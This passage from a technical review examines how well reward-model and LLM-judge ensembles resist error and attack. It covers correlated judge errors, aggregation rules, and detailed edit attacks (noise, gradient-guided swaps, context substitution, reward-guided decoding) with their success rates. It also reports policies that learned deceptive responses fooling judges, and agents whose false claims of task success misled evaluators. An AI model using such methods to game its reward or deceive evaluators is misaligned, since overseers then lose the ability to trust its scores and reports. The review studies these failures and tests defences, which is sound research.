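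These are upper bounds, and actual errors can be much smaller. Afrin and Shihab simulated normally distributed errors for 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates. The average largest error never exceeded 79% of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

The proof covers the mean and any other fixed weights, with $v$ recalculated for those weights. The overrating bound also applies to the minimum, because the lowest score is never above the mean. The bound on lost quality does not apply to the minimum, which may reject the best candidate when a single member underrates it.

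### When the search leaves the assumed distribution

An edit search uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, so its candidates don't come from a fixed distribution. Afrin and Shihab extend their bounds to this kind of search, provided that the ensemble's error on the next candidate still averages zero and has the same limit on its tails, given all the earlier candidates and scores. This means the earlier results must not reveal where the ensemble overrates text.

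Edit attacks are designed to find text that the ensemble overrates. Once the search holds a text overrated by one point, most small changes to it will produce texts that are also overrated by about one point, so the next error no longer averages zero. For example, a search might try 16 edits per step, keep the best, and add 0.2 to the error each time. After 20 steps it would have tried 320 candidates and built up an error of 4.0, while the bound for 320 candidates (with $v = 0.625$) is about 2.7. This doesn't disprove the bound, because the bound assumes errors that average zero, and the search broke that condition at its first successful step. Reinforcement learning can break the condition in the same way, and Afrin and Shihab exclude repeated training of a policy against the ensemble from their guarantee.

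A common scale with fixed limits does not by itself guarantee a useful bound. Acharya and colleagues note that scores confined to a fixed range are automatically sub-Gaussian, but if both scores and qualities lie between 0 and 10, the range alone guarantees only $v = 100$. With 32 candidates, the bound is then 26 points, which is useless on a ten-point scale.

Errors without such limits can have heavier tails than the bound allows. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers scores whose tails shrink roughly like $e^{-t^\theta}$. Its bound for best-of-$K$ sampling grows as $(\log K)^{1/\theta}$, which is the usual square root when $\theta = 2$. Going from 32 to 1,024 candidates doubles the bound when $\theta = 1$, compared with a 41% increase when $\theta = 2$.

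The error can grow without the response getting worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting for a high score still selects for quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the quality of the selected response changes as the number of candidates grows, assuming that true quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, quality keeps rising towards that limit. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it levels off. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t-distribution, quality eventually returns to that of a random response, because a very high score then indicates a huge error more than a good response.

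Even normal errors can lead to a worse result than that when they are largest on poor responses. The top scores then go to poor responses that happened to receive a large error, and Gui and colleagues show that the selected response can be worse than a random one. This case seems especially relevant to edited text, because garbled responses are poor and unlike anything in the training data.

A test with few candidates can't rule out these failures. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until the number of candidates approaches 1,000. A system that improves steadily up to 32 candidates may still get worse with more.

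### A simple model of an edit

The variance formula describes errors that occur by chance. For an edit that someone has found by searching, a cruder model is more useful. It is only an illustration. Suppose an edit raises one member's score by $g$ and each other member's score by $t \times g$, where $t$ measures how well the edit transfers. The mean rises by

$$\frac{g\,(1+(J-1)t)}{J}$$

With five members and $g = 2$, the rise is 0.4 when nothing transfers and 1.2 when $t = 0.5$. The table also gives the rise under the other rules, assuming that the members gave the text equal scores before the edit.

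| Transfer t | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the chosen response leads by one point, the edit reverses the ranking under the mean once $t$ exceeds 0.375, and under the median or minimum once $t$ exceeds 0.5. The choice of rule therefore matters most when transfer is low. Adding members has little effect on these results, because the mean's rise approaches $t \times g$ as the ensemble grows and the rises in the median and minimum don't change.

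Measuring $t$ on edits made against one member is likely to underestimate its value for an attacker who optimises against the combined score.

Transfer is also hard to predict from how the members react to small changes. *TRS* (2021) derives upper and lower bounds on transfer between image classifiers from the similarity of their gradients and the smoothness of the models. A model's gradient indicates which small changes to the input affect it most, and a model is smooth if its gradient changes slowly as the input changes. Low gradient similarity alone did not guarantee low transfer, because the gradients of models that are not smooth can differ at one input and align at a nearby one. A word replacement can't be made arbitrarily small, so gradients at the original text may be an even poorer guide to transfer between reward models.

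Low transfer is also not enough if each member is weak. An edit with $g = 6$ and $t = 0.1$ raises the mean of five by 1.68, which is more than the edit with $g = 2$ and $t = 0.5$. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found a similar problem with image classifiers. Training an ensemble for low transfer raised its robustness only from 43.3% to 45.5%, because each member was still too easy to attack directly.

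### How many members an attacker must fool

The breakdown point is the smallest share of members whose corruption can push the combined score arbitrarily far from its original value. One corrupted member is enough for the mean. An attacker can move a mean of $J$ scores by $B$ by moving one score by $J \times B$, so adding members only increases the change needed in that score. Moving the median arbitrarily far requires corrupting a majority of members if their number is odd, or exactly half if it is even. Some sources instead define the breakdown point as the largest share of corrupted members a rule can withstand. By that convention, *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) reports a breakdown point of one third for a median of three and zero for any mean.

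*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that no rule can do better than half if adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the result. The identification problem arises here too, because if two members score a text 2 and two score it 8, you can't tell from the scores which pair is corrupted.

One fooled reward model can move an ensemble's mean arbitrarily far because its scores have no fixed limits. If five judges grade from 1 to 10, one of them can move the mean by at most 1.8 points. A median that has not broken down can still move. If two members that were not fooled score a text 1.2 and 2.4, a fooled third member can push the median up to 2.4, which may be enough for the text to win a close comparison.

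The median's advantage is clearest when errors are rare but enormous. Suppose each of three members independently overrates 1% of texts by a huge amount. With a single member, this inflates 47% of picks from 64 candidates, as in the earlier example. The mean is inflated if any of the three members errs, which raises the share to 85%. The median is inflated only when at least two members err on the same text, which affects about 2% of picks. If all three members share the same quirk, the share is 47% under every rule. An attacker can deliberately create such shared errors with an edit that transfers well between members. The edit corrupts a majority at once, so the median's guarantee no longer applies.

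The next table compares the aggregation rules for a five-member ensemble and shows how lopsided the minimum is. Its last two columns assume independent normal errors with variance 1.

| Rule | Members needed to push the score up without limit | Members needed to push it down without limit | Average error | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.29 |
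| Minimum | 5 | 1 | −1.16 | 0.45 |

When errors are normal and no member is corrupted, the mean is the most accurate rule, and Acharya and colleagues call it optimal in that case. The median protects against corrupted members, but its variance is about 43% higher than the mean's. The minimum understates the score by more than one standard deviation on average. The understatement is largest for texts on which members differ most, so it does not cancel in comparisons as a constant would.

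Taking the minimum score can penalize good texts. Suppose three members score an unusual but excellent answer 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, and a bland answer 1.5, 1.4 and 1.6. The mean and the median rank the excellent answer higher, but the minimum ranks the bland one higher, by 1.4 to 1.0. Adding members makes such mistakes more common. If each member independently gives low scores to 5% of good texts, 23% of good texts will get a low score from at least one member of an ensemble of five, and 40% will in an ensemble of ten.

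## How often reward models and judges make the same mistakes

Averaging an ensemble's scores helps less when its members make the same errors. Several studies have measured how correlated these errors are, or something close to it, on ordinary text. Most of them tested general language models that acted as judges or answered questions, so their figures are only a guide to reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Reward models fine-tuned on the same comparisons probably share more errors than these language models do, unless they start from separately pretrained networks, as those of Eisenstein and colleagues did.

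### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers as judges on the same 1,000 items. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For each item, the judge had to decide whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

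Kohli gave each judge a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right, then computed the correlation between each pair of judges. The mean correlation over the 36 pairs was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. This matches the published figure (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of items but not from the choice of judges. At the same mean correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to 2.56 independent ones.

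All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%) and all nine were right on 290. If they had made the same number of errors independently, the expected counts would have been about 0.04 and 29. The judges voted unanimously on 319 items, so on 29 of the 51 they all chose the same wrong label, and looking for disagreement between judges could not have flagged those errors.

Some of this correlation comes from ambiguous items. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the sample on which the human annotators disagreed most. The majority label may be doubtful on those items, which would make all the judges look wrong together, as noise in a gold score does. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the mean correlation fell to 0.060. On the 179 items where at least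 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of sentence problems and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses. The last column below gives the accuracy Kohli's simulation predicts for judges with the same error rates on easy and hard items but otherwise independent errors.

| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Panel vote | Best judge | Vote if errors were independent |
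|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Of the four tasks, RewardBench is the most similar to what a reward model does, and it has the highest correlation. The best judge beat the panel on three of the four tasks. Kohli identified that judge using the same items it was scored on, which inflates its score, but a lead of 6.5 points on 1,000 items is unlikely to be luck.

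Learned aggregators recovered little of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their accuracy and using the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates without knowing the right answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent. Weights based on the correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1%, still below the best judge, and lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation, but asking the judges to reason before answering raised it to 0.456.

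### Related models and accurate models

Choosing judges from different developers made little difference to the correlation in Kohli's panel. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each developer, the remaining seven had an effective number of 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for panels of seven.

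That panel has only two same-developer pairs, which is too few to settle the matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses hundreds of models' published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. For 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

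Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models predict more agreement. On Helm, their regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a company adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company about 7, and a shared base architecture about 8. How much accuracy matters relative to a shared company or architecture therefore depends on the collection of models.

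Whether two models are related is also not always public. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-V3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no announced connection between the two models.

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, a task more like assigning a reward score. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure may be too high, because noise in the human ratings counts as a shared error.

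More accurate models agree more often simply because they are both right more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed probability that two models choose the same option and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability for two independent models of the same accuracy. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

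In a second experiment, nine models judged whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without seeing the right answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a Llama model that was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish that similarity causes the higher marks. If it does, a panel of judges similar to the policy will overrate many of the same answers.

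Choosing the most accurate models for an ensemble reduces each member's error but tends to make their errors more correlated, while choosing a more varied set can mean accepting weaker models.

### When every model is wrong

The correlation between pairs of judges does not determine how often a whole panel fails, even when it is known precisely. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half of all items, and no pair's errors are correlated. If the errors are fully independent, all three judges are wrong on 12.5% of items. If instead either exactly one judge or all three are wrong on every item, with the four possible patterns equally common, each pair is still uncorrelated, but all three judges are wrong on 25% of items. If either none or exactly two are wrong on every item, again with equally common patterns, the three are never all wrong, but the majority is wrong on 75% of items. The effective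 number of judges is three in every case.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general version of this point and measures how often models fail together. The models answered questions rather than judging responses, but they included recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3%. A simpler one, based on the average correlation, was accurate for two models but underestimated the rate for all 67 by a factor of about 2.5.

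Chen's explanation is that some questions defeat every model at once. If this happens on a share $\pi$ of questions, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability $\alpha_0$, then $m$ models are all wrong with probability

$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^m$$

With $\pi = 0.05$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.3$, the probability that all the models fail together is 7.6% for three models and 5.0% for nine. Adding more models can't lower it below 5%. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 17 joint failures, and an error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong at once.

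Shared mistakes are also harder to detect with multiple-choice questions, because some model in a large pool may pick the right option by luck. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each question right when options were given, but every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 without them. Benchmarks for reward models usually offer only two or a few responses, so they may understate how often all members of an ensemble are wrong on the same question.

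Repeated samples from one model make a particularly weak ensemble. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between samples from the best model, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. At a correlation of 0.80, sixteen votes are equivalent to only 1.23 independent votes. In a matched comparison with three votes each, the different models beat the repeated samples by 2.7 points on average. But when Chen combined models of unequal accuracy, the majority vote was usually worse than the best member.

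### Records that claim success

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of whether AI agents had completed tasks on computers and phones. The judges read the agents' actions, stated reasoning and last few screenshots in 1,019 records, which human annotators had also labelled. The top judges' verdicts had an average agreement of about 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

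This 0.71 measures how often the judges agree, including when both are right, so it can't be used as the error correlation in the effective-number formula. Two judges that are each right 89% of the time would have a kappa of about 0.61 even if their errors were independent, because both would usually be right. A more informative result is that a majority vote among the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge, at several times the cost.

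For 99% of the records, at least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict. This doesn't show that a better aggregator is possible, because a pool containing one judge that always answers yes and another that always answers no would reach 100%. An aggregator still needs a way to select the correct verdict when the judges disagree.

The judges also tended to err in the same direction. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task, and this made up two-thirds of all errors. Sun and colleagues trace this to the judges' reliance on the agent's account. Removing the agent's text changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. On a subset with many failed runs that looked like successes, the best judge's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 69.7%, and the judges' average accuracy was 52%. The agents had not been optimised against these judges, but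 their false claims of success still misled many judges at once.

### Text optimised against one judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, optimised text against one judge, then tested whether it also fooled other judges. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, then trained policies using one small judge's scores as the reward. Some of the small judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first.

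The policies learned to get very high scores from the judges that trained them. When those judges scored directly, the gold judge's scores eventually fell, so the gold judge did not share the flaws that the policies exploited. When the policies trained with larger judges that had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, the gold judge's scores rose too, but the responses had become deceptive. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of these responses and found that all of them used the same strategy. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times but could not counter it.

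Some transfer to gpt-oss-120b is unsurprising, because the small judges had learned from it. But the deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred an 8-billion-parameter policy's responses to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. Policies built on two other models did less well.

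Liu and colleagues also measured how closely each small judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary responses, using a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary text | Did the policy's high scores transfer to the gold judge? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 0.878 | No |
| 14B, direct score with a written rubric | 0.897 | No |
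| 4B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 0.851 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 0.860 | No |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 0.859 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 0.893 | Yes |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary text did not predict whether text optimised against it would also fool the gold judge. The 14-billion-parameter direct-scoring judge agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet only the text optimised against the smaller judge fooled the gold judge. The absence of transfer also doesn't guarantee that an ensemble of the two judges would be safe, because these policies never trained against a combined score.

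The correlation between ensemble members' errors on ordinary items can't give the chance that one edit fools every member. A high correlation may come from difficult questions, which gives an attacker little to exploit on an easy one. Members can also share a serious flaw even when the correlation is low. Suppose a phrase adds 5 points to every member's score but appears in only one ordinary text in 10,000. If each member's error variance is otherwise 1, the phrase raises the correlation by at most about 0.0025, too little to notice. An attacker who finds the phrase can add it to every response and gain 5 points each time.

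## Text edits against single reward models

An ensemble is only worth using if attackers can fool its members individually. Published estimates of how often edits fool a single reward model range from 0% to more than 99%. They vary mainly because attackers searched for different lengths of time, started from different text and defined success differently.

### Three kinds of edit that nearly always work

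Tamber and colleagues at the University of Waterloo ran the most detailed test and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on two public collections of comparisons, then attacked it on the 100 RewardBench 2 prompts that every model in the test had ranked correctly. The attacker edits each prompt's three rejected responses separately, for 300 attacks of each kind. The search scores 256 candidates per step and has up to 512 steps to make the edited response outscore the chosen one.

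Character and word noise succeeded in 93.3% of attacks, gradient-guided token swaps in 95.3%, and context-based substitution in 99.3%, or 298 of 300. Only the gradient-guided swaps require the reward model's parameters, and they succeeded only slightly more often than character and word noise. Keeping the parameters secret therefore offers little protection if the attacker can query the model's scores many thousands of times.

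Inserting an unrelated sentence into the chosen response raised its score in only 2.33% of cases. This is an average over randomly drawn sentences, with no search for the most effective ones. If each sentence had an independent 2.33% chance of raising the score, an attacker who tried 100 of them on one response would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. The true probability is likely below 90% because successes probably cluster on certain responses, but 2.33% still understates what a persistent attacker could do. However, slightly raising the score of a response that was already preferred does less harm than making a bad response outscore a good one.

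### How much of the text has to change

Attacks on the untrained model took an average of 97.9 steps for noise, 93.8 for gradient-guided swaps and 48.6 for substitution. These averages cover only successful attacks according to the table's caption, but count each failure as 512 steps according to the description of the method. If failures are included, successful noise attacks took about 68 steps on average and successful substitution attacks about 45. Either way, the attacker makes dozens of changes, and the edited text may look nothing like the original.

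Tamber and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks for help producing racist insults, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies. They edited only the later part of the rejected response, and it scored higher than the refusal after 195 context-based substitutions, 371 gradient-guided swaps or 4,295 character and word edits, the last far above the main test's 512-step limit. The character and word edits and the gradient-guided swaps left the edited text close to unreadable.

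The substitutions left the response fairly readable but changed what it says. It now ends by warning that producing such content is not allowed. The earlier instructions remain, so the refusal is still better, but the edited response is arguably less bad than the original, and some of its rise in score may be deserved. An attacker who can replace words freely, guided by a model that favours plausible text, can move a response towards what the reward model was trained to score highly, so some of the 99.3% may reflect real improvement.

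### Training against one kind of edit

Tamber and colleagues then tried to make the reward model more robust by adding attacked text to its training. For noise, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, they make one change to each response $y$, which gives an edited version $\tilde{y}$, and add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + w\,\max\big(0,\ r(x,\tilde{y}) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

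The penalty is zero if the edit lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. If the edit raises the score by 0.5, the penalty is $0.25w$, where the weight $w$ sets the strength of the training. A fourth method slightly shifts the token embeddings in the direction that most increases the loss and also trains on the shifted version. A fifth method pushes the scores of a response and its paraphrase closer together. The combined method uses the first four.

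The table gives each attack's success rate against reward models trained at medium strength, the setting Tamber and colleagues chose to minimise validation loss.

| Training | Noise | Gradient-guided swaps | Substitution | Average steps, substitution | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 49 | 2.33% |
| Noise | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 71 | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 76 | 2.04% |
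| Shifted token vectors | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 66 | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 74 | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 61 | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 83 | 0.03% |

Training against gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of those swaps by 27 points and of noise by almost 20, but of substitution by only about 2. Combined training did no better against substitution. None of the methods trained on substitutions, so these results test whether robustness carries over to a new kind of edit. It did to some extent, since substitution attacks needed more steps against every trained model, but the limit of 512 steps was high enough to allow the extra steps.

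The protection against inserted sentences also extended to noise attacks, whose success rate fell from 93.3% to 85.0%. The same training made a reranker, a model that orders search results, slightly more vulnerable. The success rate against it rose from 94.2% to 96.2% for noise attacks and from 97.9% to 100% for gradient-guided swaps.

Stronger training gave more protection. At the highest strength, training against gradient-guided swaps alone reduced the success rate to 30.3% for noise, 42.0% for gradient-guided swaps and 89.7% for substitution. All three rates are lower than those of the combined model, which used medium strengths. The combined model was clearly better against inserted sentences, which raised the score in 0.03% of cases, compared with 1.04% for the strongly trained model. Tamber and colleagues conclude that combining methods typically makes reward models most robust, but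 against noise, swaps and substitution, the strength of the training mattered at least as much as the combination.

Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly. Averaged over two benchmarks, the untrained model chose the better response 63.3% of the time, the combined model 62.9%, and the model with the strongest training against gradient-guided swaps 62.8%.

A larger budget would probably have raised all these success rates, as it did in Tamber and colleagues' test on search-engine models, where the rate against a noise-trained model rose from 9.3% to 78.0%. That test used only noise, so we can't use it to estimate how far the combined reward model's 62.7% would rise. But searches that failed within 512 steps might succeed if they continued, so 62.7% is a lower bound for an attacker who searches longer. The budget was not large either, since running the gradient-guided attack on one reward model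 took about 24 hours on a single GPU, or about five minutes per response.

### Size, data and reinforcement learning

Some reward models resist edits fairly well without being trained on attacked text. The three sizes of reward model that Tamber and colleagues compared come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Its developers trained the series on 26 million comparisons, apparently with no attacked text among them. The middle-sized model starts from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the reward model that Tamber and colleagues trained themselves.

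| Skywork-Reward-V2 model | Noise | Gradient-guided swaps | Substitution | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The 3-billion-parameter model does about as well as the combined model against noise and gradient-guided swaps, and better against substitution. The large training set can't fully explain this, because the other two models were trained on the same data and did much worse. The 3-billion-parameter model may just happen to put a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses, so an edit has to raise the score by more.

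Robustness to edits also seems to help in reinforcement learning. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies against an ordinary reward model and against two versions with combined training. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the policies' responses to 1,774 prompts. The policies trained with the more robust reward models won 46% to 47% of comparisons and lost 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. They also drifted less from their starting point. The differences are statistically significant but small, and the judge is a language model that could share some of the reward models' errors. Better ordinary accuracy probably doesn't explain the result, because the more strongly trained reward model was only 0.2 points more accurate than the ordinary one.

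### Why another test found that edits rarely work

Bukharin and colleagues, mainly at NVIDIA, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025. They used two existing edit attacks as baselines for their own method, which trains a policy to produce misjudged responses and succeeded almost every time. The baselines were TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, and StyleAdv, which had a language model rewrite each response in one of five styles, such as Shakespearean English or satire.

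The target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the preferences of a larger one, which served as the gold model. Under the standard criterion, an attack succeeds if the target scores the edited response above the original while the gold model scores it below. Under the strict criterion, the target must score the edited response above the policy's average, and the gold model must score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below that average. On 128 test prompts, TextFooler succeeded 18.8% of the time under the standard criterion and 0% under the strict one. StyleAdv never succeeded under either.

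| | Tamber and colleagues | Bukharin and colleagues (TextFooler) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per text | Up to about 131,000 | 50 or 100 |
| Permitted changes | Typos, any token, or any word that fits the context | Synonyms |
| Starting text | A rejected response | An ordinary response from the policy |
| Edited text must outscore | The chosen response | Its own original |
| Gold score must fall | No | Yes |
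| Success rate | 93.3% to 99.3% | 18.8%, or 0% under the strict criterion |

Tamber and colleagues' search was much larger than Bukharin and colleagues'. The TextFooler attack in Bukharin and colleagues' paper made 50 attempts per prompt according to one passage and 100 according to another. Tamber and colleagues' search scores 256 candidates in a single step, and their substitution attack on the untrained model took about 49 steps on average, or roughly 12,000 candidates.

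Whether an attack succeeds depends on both the starting text and the success criterion. A rejected response is already worse than the chosen one, so the attacker only has to raise its score. With an ordinary response, the edit has to lower the gold model's score while raising the target's, but TextFooler chooses synonyms to keep the meaning. Under the strict criterion, swapping synonyms would have to turn an average response into one of the worst the policy could write. A 0% success rate is expected from an attack designed to preserve the text's quality, so it provides almost no evidence that the reward model is robust.

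Even the standard criterion may miss some failures. Bukharin and colleagues kept the edited versions that raised the target's score most, so the target's score presumably rose in most cases. If so, the gold model's score usually didn't fall. Perhaps the edits were harmless or improved the text, but the gold model may also have shared the target's mistakes, since the target had learned from the gold model's preferences.

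Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the older attacks fail partly because researchers designed them for weaker models such as BERT. The results from Tamber and colleagues count against this as a general explanation. Their attacks use similar kinds of edits, with fewer restrictions and far more search, and succeed against a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters between 84% and 94% of the time.

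When Bukharin and colleagues attacked three larger public reward models, TextFooler's success rate depended heavily on who decided whether the edited response was worse.

| Target | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 38% | 2% |

Within each row, the targets and the attack are the same, but the rates differ between the two language models by a factor of about 20 or more. The human ratings fall in between, but they cover only about 50 attacks per method, so each has a standard error of about 5 points.

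### Fixed changes without a search

Even an edit that nobody has optimised can make a reward model prefer the wrong response. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 changes, none of which depends on the model under test, to RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Some changes, such as paraphrasing or translating into Spanish and back, at least roughly preserve the meaning. Others, such as putting ten quotation marks on either side of both responses, make both look odd but should not change which one is better. A few are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the faulty one.

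They tested ten of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark, including three that generate a verdict as text. Small and large models of both types lost accuracy, in some cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. This suggests that different changes hurt different models, which an ensemble needs in order to help. But accuracy figures alone can't show this, because two models with different accuracy may still fail on mostly the same pairs.

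In the benchmark's mathematics problems, every correct response puts the final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to 73% in the case they highlight. A reward model that has learned to favor boxed answers does well on the original benchmark. Every other model trained on similar data could learn the same shortcut, and an ensemble of such models would agree on the wrong answer when the formats are swapped.

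Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. The next table compares its accuracy with that of a normally trained model, before and after the text edits.

| Subset | Normal training, original text | Normal training, changed text | Paraphrase training, original text | Paraphrase training, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
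| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The paraphrase-trained model lost less accuracy than the normally trained model on every subset when the text was changed. On safety, this was only because it was less accurate on the original text, and the normally trained model was more accurate on the changed text. On the other three subsets, the paraphrase-trained model was 3 to 4 points more accurate on the changed text, even though paraphrases were the only changes it had trained on. The benefit on reasoning came entirely from changes other than paraphrasing, which lowered the paraphrase-trained model's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 4.9 for the normally trained model.

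A difference in the tests may explain why this result seems to conflict with Tamber and colleagues' finding that paraphrase training barely helped. A fixed change produces one new version of each response, so the accuracy afterwards reflects a typical error, while a search tries thousands of versions and keeps the one with the largest error. Training can reduce the typical error but still leave enough large errors for a search to find. The models, data and training strengths also differed, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

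The paraphrase-trained model was also more useful for selecting responses. When Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, or trained a policy on the picks, Llama 3 70B judged the results and preferred those from the paraphrase-trained model in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama 3 70B had also written the paraphrases.

### Responses written to be misjudged

Instead of editing a finished response, an attacker can steer the writing of a new one. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do this one token at a time. To produce a bad response with a high score, they start from a policy trained on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each position the policy proposes its most likely next tokens. The attacker then adds the token $t$ with the highest value of

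$$r(x, y_{<i}, t) + \alpha \log \pi(t \mid x, y_{<i})$$

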